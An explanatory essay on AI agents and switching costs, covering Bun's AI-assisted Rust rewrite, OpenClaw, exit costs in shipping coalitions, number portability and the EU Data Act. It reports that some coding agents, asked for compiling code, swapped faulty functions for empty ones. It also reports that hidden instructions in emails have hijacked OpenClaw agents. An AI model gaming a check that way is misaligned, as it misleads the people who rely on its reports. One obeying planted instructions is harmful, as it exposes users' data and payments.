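Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he grew tired of the crashes that memory mistakes caused. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and until recently the choice of language had been "a one-way decision" for such a project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he converted all of it to Rust in eleven days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once.

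Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and wrote the answers up as a guide. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The first complete draft did not work, and at one stage about 16,000 errors kept it from compiling. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he changed their instructions. He merged the new version only after it had passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Those tests were written in a third language, so they could be used on both the old program and the new one.

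At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The AI took about a thirtieth of that time and, if each engineer cost $250,000 a year, cost a little over a fifth as much. Finishing faster probably also saves money. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite expected to take nine months can take eighteen or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the team then has to add to the new one.

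Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of three engineers is his own. At least one of his claims has some independent support. He wrote that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already ran on the new version, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in the copy on his own computer.

Bun was close to an ideal case for Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument. Its owners had all of the code, needed no outsider's consent, and had tests for almost everything. The conversion still introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

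Ana doesn't have a million checks, but her delegate could build a modest substitute by replaying last year's bookings under the rival's rules and comparing the costs and delivery dates. The delegate would need the full booking history, and the replay would not show how the rival's members behave when a container is late.

### Changing the model with one command

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald (2026) explains that its central program, the Gateway, stores the user's memories and preferences on that computer and manages connections to services such as email and calendars. For each task, the Gateway sends the relevant information to whichever language model the user has chosen. The user can switch models with a one-line command without moving those memories or connections.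 Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have launched similar products, and Nvidia has built one on OpenClaw.

FitzGerald concludes that lock-in is "a design choice, not a technical reality". OpenClaw is good evidence for this in the case of stored memory and connections. It also writes readable activity logs to the user's machine, so Ana would keep a full record from which a delegate's memory could be rebuilt.

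However, the one-line command doesn't make the new model behave like the old one. The analyst Mike Gualtieri warned that two models may react differently to the same instructions, and the companies in VentureBeat's survey typically needed weeks to adapt after a swap. Gualtieri also told IT Brew that users can narrow the difference by splitting an agent's work into small, simple tasks and stating precisely what it should do in each. For example, "If a container is more than two days late, email the customer and ask me before rebooking" leaves the model less to decide than "Be careful with late containers." But writing out each rule takes Ana time, and she probably won't think of all the rules her old delegate was following.

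Keeping everything at home also carries security risks. Attackers have used malicious add-ons to steal OpenClaw users' data, and have hidden instructions in emails and web pages to take control of the agent. A company that provides an assistant handles its security, whereas OpenClaw users have to do more of this work themselves. A small importer might reasonably prefer some lock-in to the risk that a stranger's email tricks her agent into redirecting her payments.

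OpenClaw separates the user from the company that supplies the model. It could help Ana's delegate leave her coalition by giving the delegate a complete memory, but it would not change the coalition's booking formats, members or deposit.

### The effect on each part of the exit cost

| Part of the exit cost | What AI makes cheaper | What AI leaves alone | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Copying records, reconnecting accounts, learning new formats | Ana's own checking, and lessons that come only once a year | More custom routines to move |
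| Specialized value | Translating between two groups' formats | Records that the coalition keeps, and a record of paying on time | Closer adaptation between members |
| Network value | Belonging to two groups, or arranging to leave together | Members who want to stay | More reliance on a large group's record of past disputes |
| Penalties | Comparing exit terms before joining | The sum that Ana owes | New fees that replace the lost inconvenience |

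AI could increase the number of custom routines by making them easier to create. Gartner's Kjell Carlsson told IT Brew that anyone in a company can now start using a new AI tool, partly because vendors subsidize it, and that the technical staff then have to support it. If Ana had five custom routines that cost $200 each to move, she would pay $1,000 to move them all. If AI cut the cost to $20 each but she now had a hundred routines, she would pay $2,000. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how many routines people build, which nobody seems to have measured.

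A large network could become more valuable because its history helps members judge whom to trust. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that each dispute a network settles makes the next one cheaper to settle. A coalition that has dealt with a thousand claims for damaged cargo can recognize a dishonest carrier faster than a new group can. That history matters more when software can produce any number of convincing fake reviews and customers. The paper therefore distinguishes a network's total size from the part of it that somebody has verified. If her rival claimed 250 members, Ana would want to know how many of them ship anything.

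On the other hand, AI can make it easier for a small group to start. A carrier's agent could offer the same container space to several coalitions and withdraw it from the others once one had booked it. The group of 50 could then show its members much the same choice of sailings as the group of 200.

A $5,000 deposit is worth $5,000 however capable Ana's delegate is. A coalition that can no longer rely on inconvenience to keep its members might raise its deposits or add a fee for leaving. That would undo some of the benefit, but Ana can compare a fee in the rules with other groups' fees before she joins, whereas she usually discovers the burden of relearning only after it has built up.

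### Belonging to two coalitions

Multi-homing gives Ana protection that a faster move cannot. Suppose she sends a quarter of her cargo to the rival coalition from the first month, and her delegate learns each coalition's ways in proportion to the cargo it handles there. With the learning speed of 0.10 used earlier, leaving her main coalition entirely after a year would cost her about $3,340 instead of $6,990, because the delegate would already know much of how the rival works. Her exit cost would peak at about $3,850 after 22 months, then decline as the delegate came to know both coalitions well. Relearning alone could not lock her in, because the cost would never reach $6,000, the value of the rival's better terms.

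Her terms would be safer too. If the rival were equally good, she would leave after a year once her terms got worse by more than about $330 a month, compared with $700 if she belonged to only one group. She would also keep getting tips from her 199 fellow members while she got to know the other 50.

In exchange, her delegate would know the main coalition less well and so save her less money there, and she might miss a discount for sending all her cargo through one group. If both groups charged membership fees, she would pay two. AI does reduce the labour of multi-homing, since a delegate can read both groups' messages and compare their prices for every shipment.

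A coalition could have good reasons to forbid its members from also joining a rival. If it has promised a carrier forty containers a week, it needs to be able to count on its members' cargo. Members who also belong to a rival might pass on confidential rates, or use the group's tips while sending their cargo elsewhere. But exclusivity also keeps rivals small and members dependent, and an operator who wanted it for that purpose would presumably give only the promise to the carrier as the reason.

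How much the rule covers can help distinguish the motives. A promise to ship thirty containers through the coalition this autumn is enough to satisfy the carrier. A rule against members booking any containers elsewhere goes far beyond that, and a ban on receiving another group's price list has nothing to do with the carrier.

FitzGerald reports that Meta blocked other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own, and that the Italian competition authority and the European Commission quickly imposed interim measures. He adds that a platform that never opens up keeps rivals out without attracting scrutiny. A coalition could likewise have no rule against outside membership but run on software that cannot work with anyone else's.

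### What number portability did to prices

Governments have reduced switching costs by law before, most clearly in telephones. *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) studies American toll-free 800 numbers. Until 1 May 1993, the three digits after the 800 identified the telephone company, so a business that switched companies had to give up a number it might have printed on every catalogue and business card. After that date, businesses could keep their numbers when they switched.

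Economic theory did not clearly predict how portability would affect prices. The law required telephone companies to charge new and existing customers the same, so they faced the trade-off behind the fat-cat effect, between charging captive customers more and attracting new ones. Portability made captive customers harder to overcharge, but it also made each new customer less valuable. Because toll-free calling was growing fast, the second effect could have been large enough to raise prices.

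Viard estimates that toll-free number portability lowered prices by about 14% for the average customer, and by more on larger contracts, whose holders were probably more locked in. He compared AT&T's bundled business contracts with and without toll-free calling. Prices hardly changed on the contracts without toll-free calling, which portability did not affect. Part of the reduction already appeared in contracts signed after regulators announced the change but before it took effect.

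Ten years later, Americans gained the same right for their mobile numbers. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that the price of a typical plan fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract, and that larger carriers cut their prices more. Customers also moved to better networks. Verizon, with the best service in the data, and AT&T, with the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon's average share of local markets rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2. All the major markets changed at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected market for comparison, and something else may have contributed to the fall in prices. They also note that research on other markets has reached mixed conclusions, and that one study found switching costs lowered prices.

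These results support Farrell and Klemperer's view that switching costs usually raise prices. They also suggest that removing one obstacle can help a good deal even when others remain. After 1993, a business that changed its toll-free provider still had to negotiate a new contract and run two systems at once for a while.

### Europe's rules on changing cloud provider

The European Union's Data Act applies a similar idea to cloud services, through which companies rent computing power and software over the internet. It has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). When a customer wants to switch, the provider must give reasonable help with the move and hand over all exportable data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, according to a summary on Mondaq. The rules also cover providers outside the Union that serve customers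 in it. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*.

The ban leaves some costs in place. Providers may still impose "proportionate" penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and the Act is unclear about how large these can be. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is also unsettled whether a customer can end such a contract early or can only have her data transferred. In the second case, a customer one year into a three-year contract could move her data for free and still owe two years of fees. The ban also covers only one-off moves. A-Team Insight notes that when a customer uses several clouds in parallel, providers may continue to charge, at cost, for moving data out. A similar rule for coalitions of AI agents would let a customer transfer her data for free when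 she leaves, but providers could still charge for transfers if she used several coalitions at once.

The rules may also become narrower. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, changes to digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would remove most of the switching duties for custom-made services under contracts older than 12 September 2025. The duties would still apply to infrastructure such as rented servers, and switching charges would still have to be removed. Austria wants to go further, and its government statement in OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) asks for the duties to focus on infrastructure, with adjustments or exemptions for software and platforms, especially custom-made ones. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise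 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own. Until the two sides agree, the original Act applies.

Custom-made services are the hardest for customers to replace, although there is a sensible argument for exempting them, since renegotiating old contracts one by one is expensive. A similar exemption for coalitions would remove the protection where members had adapted most closely to one another.

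### How far such rules could reach into a coalition

The Data Act probably does not cover a group like Ana's, unless a company runs the group's shared software as a cloud service for its members. Similar rules written for coalitions could fairly easily reduce two parts of her exit cost. A duty to export each member's records in a common format would reduce relearning, and a ban on exit charges would remove some penalties. The ban would need to exempt deposits that cover broken promises, because without them carriers would have less reason to trust the group.

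AI makes export rights of this kind more useful. People in the European Union already have a right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable format, but they often get gigabytes of files that few people can read. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, had 15 people download their own records from Amazon and Google. Agents then ranked lists that mixed items each person had later bought with 40 items they had not. Using the Amazon records alone, the agents put at least one real purchase in the top five 86.6% of the time, and adding the Google records raised this to 90.0%. The gain is small, and predicting purchases is easier than moving a business. Still, an ordinary commercial agent could use files that most people would never open. Wang and colleagues also warn that platforms have the incentive and the resources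 to do only what a portability rule strictly requires.

Specialized value is harder for regulators to preserve when someone switches coalitions. A common booking format would help, but a regulator cannot order the rival's members to know Ana's habits. If a coalition gave discounts for a record of paying on time, a regulator could require it to certify that record, but a rival could still ignore it.

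Portability rules don't reduce the loss of network value. Number portability never had to, because people who changed telephone company could still call everyone on the old network. If Ana leaves the 200 for the 50 on her own, she loses $1,490 a month in network value, however well her data moves. To reduce that loss, a regulator would have to require coalitions to share information or space with one another, or forbid them to demand exclusivity beyond the cargo a member has already promised. The second rule is simpler, and it would let each coalition keep its tips for its own members. Ana could then join the rival without leaving her present group, and decide how much cargo to send to each.
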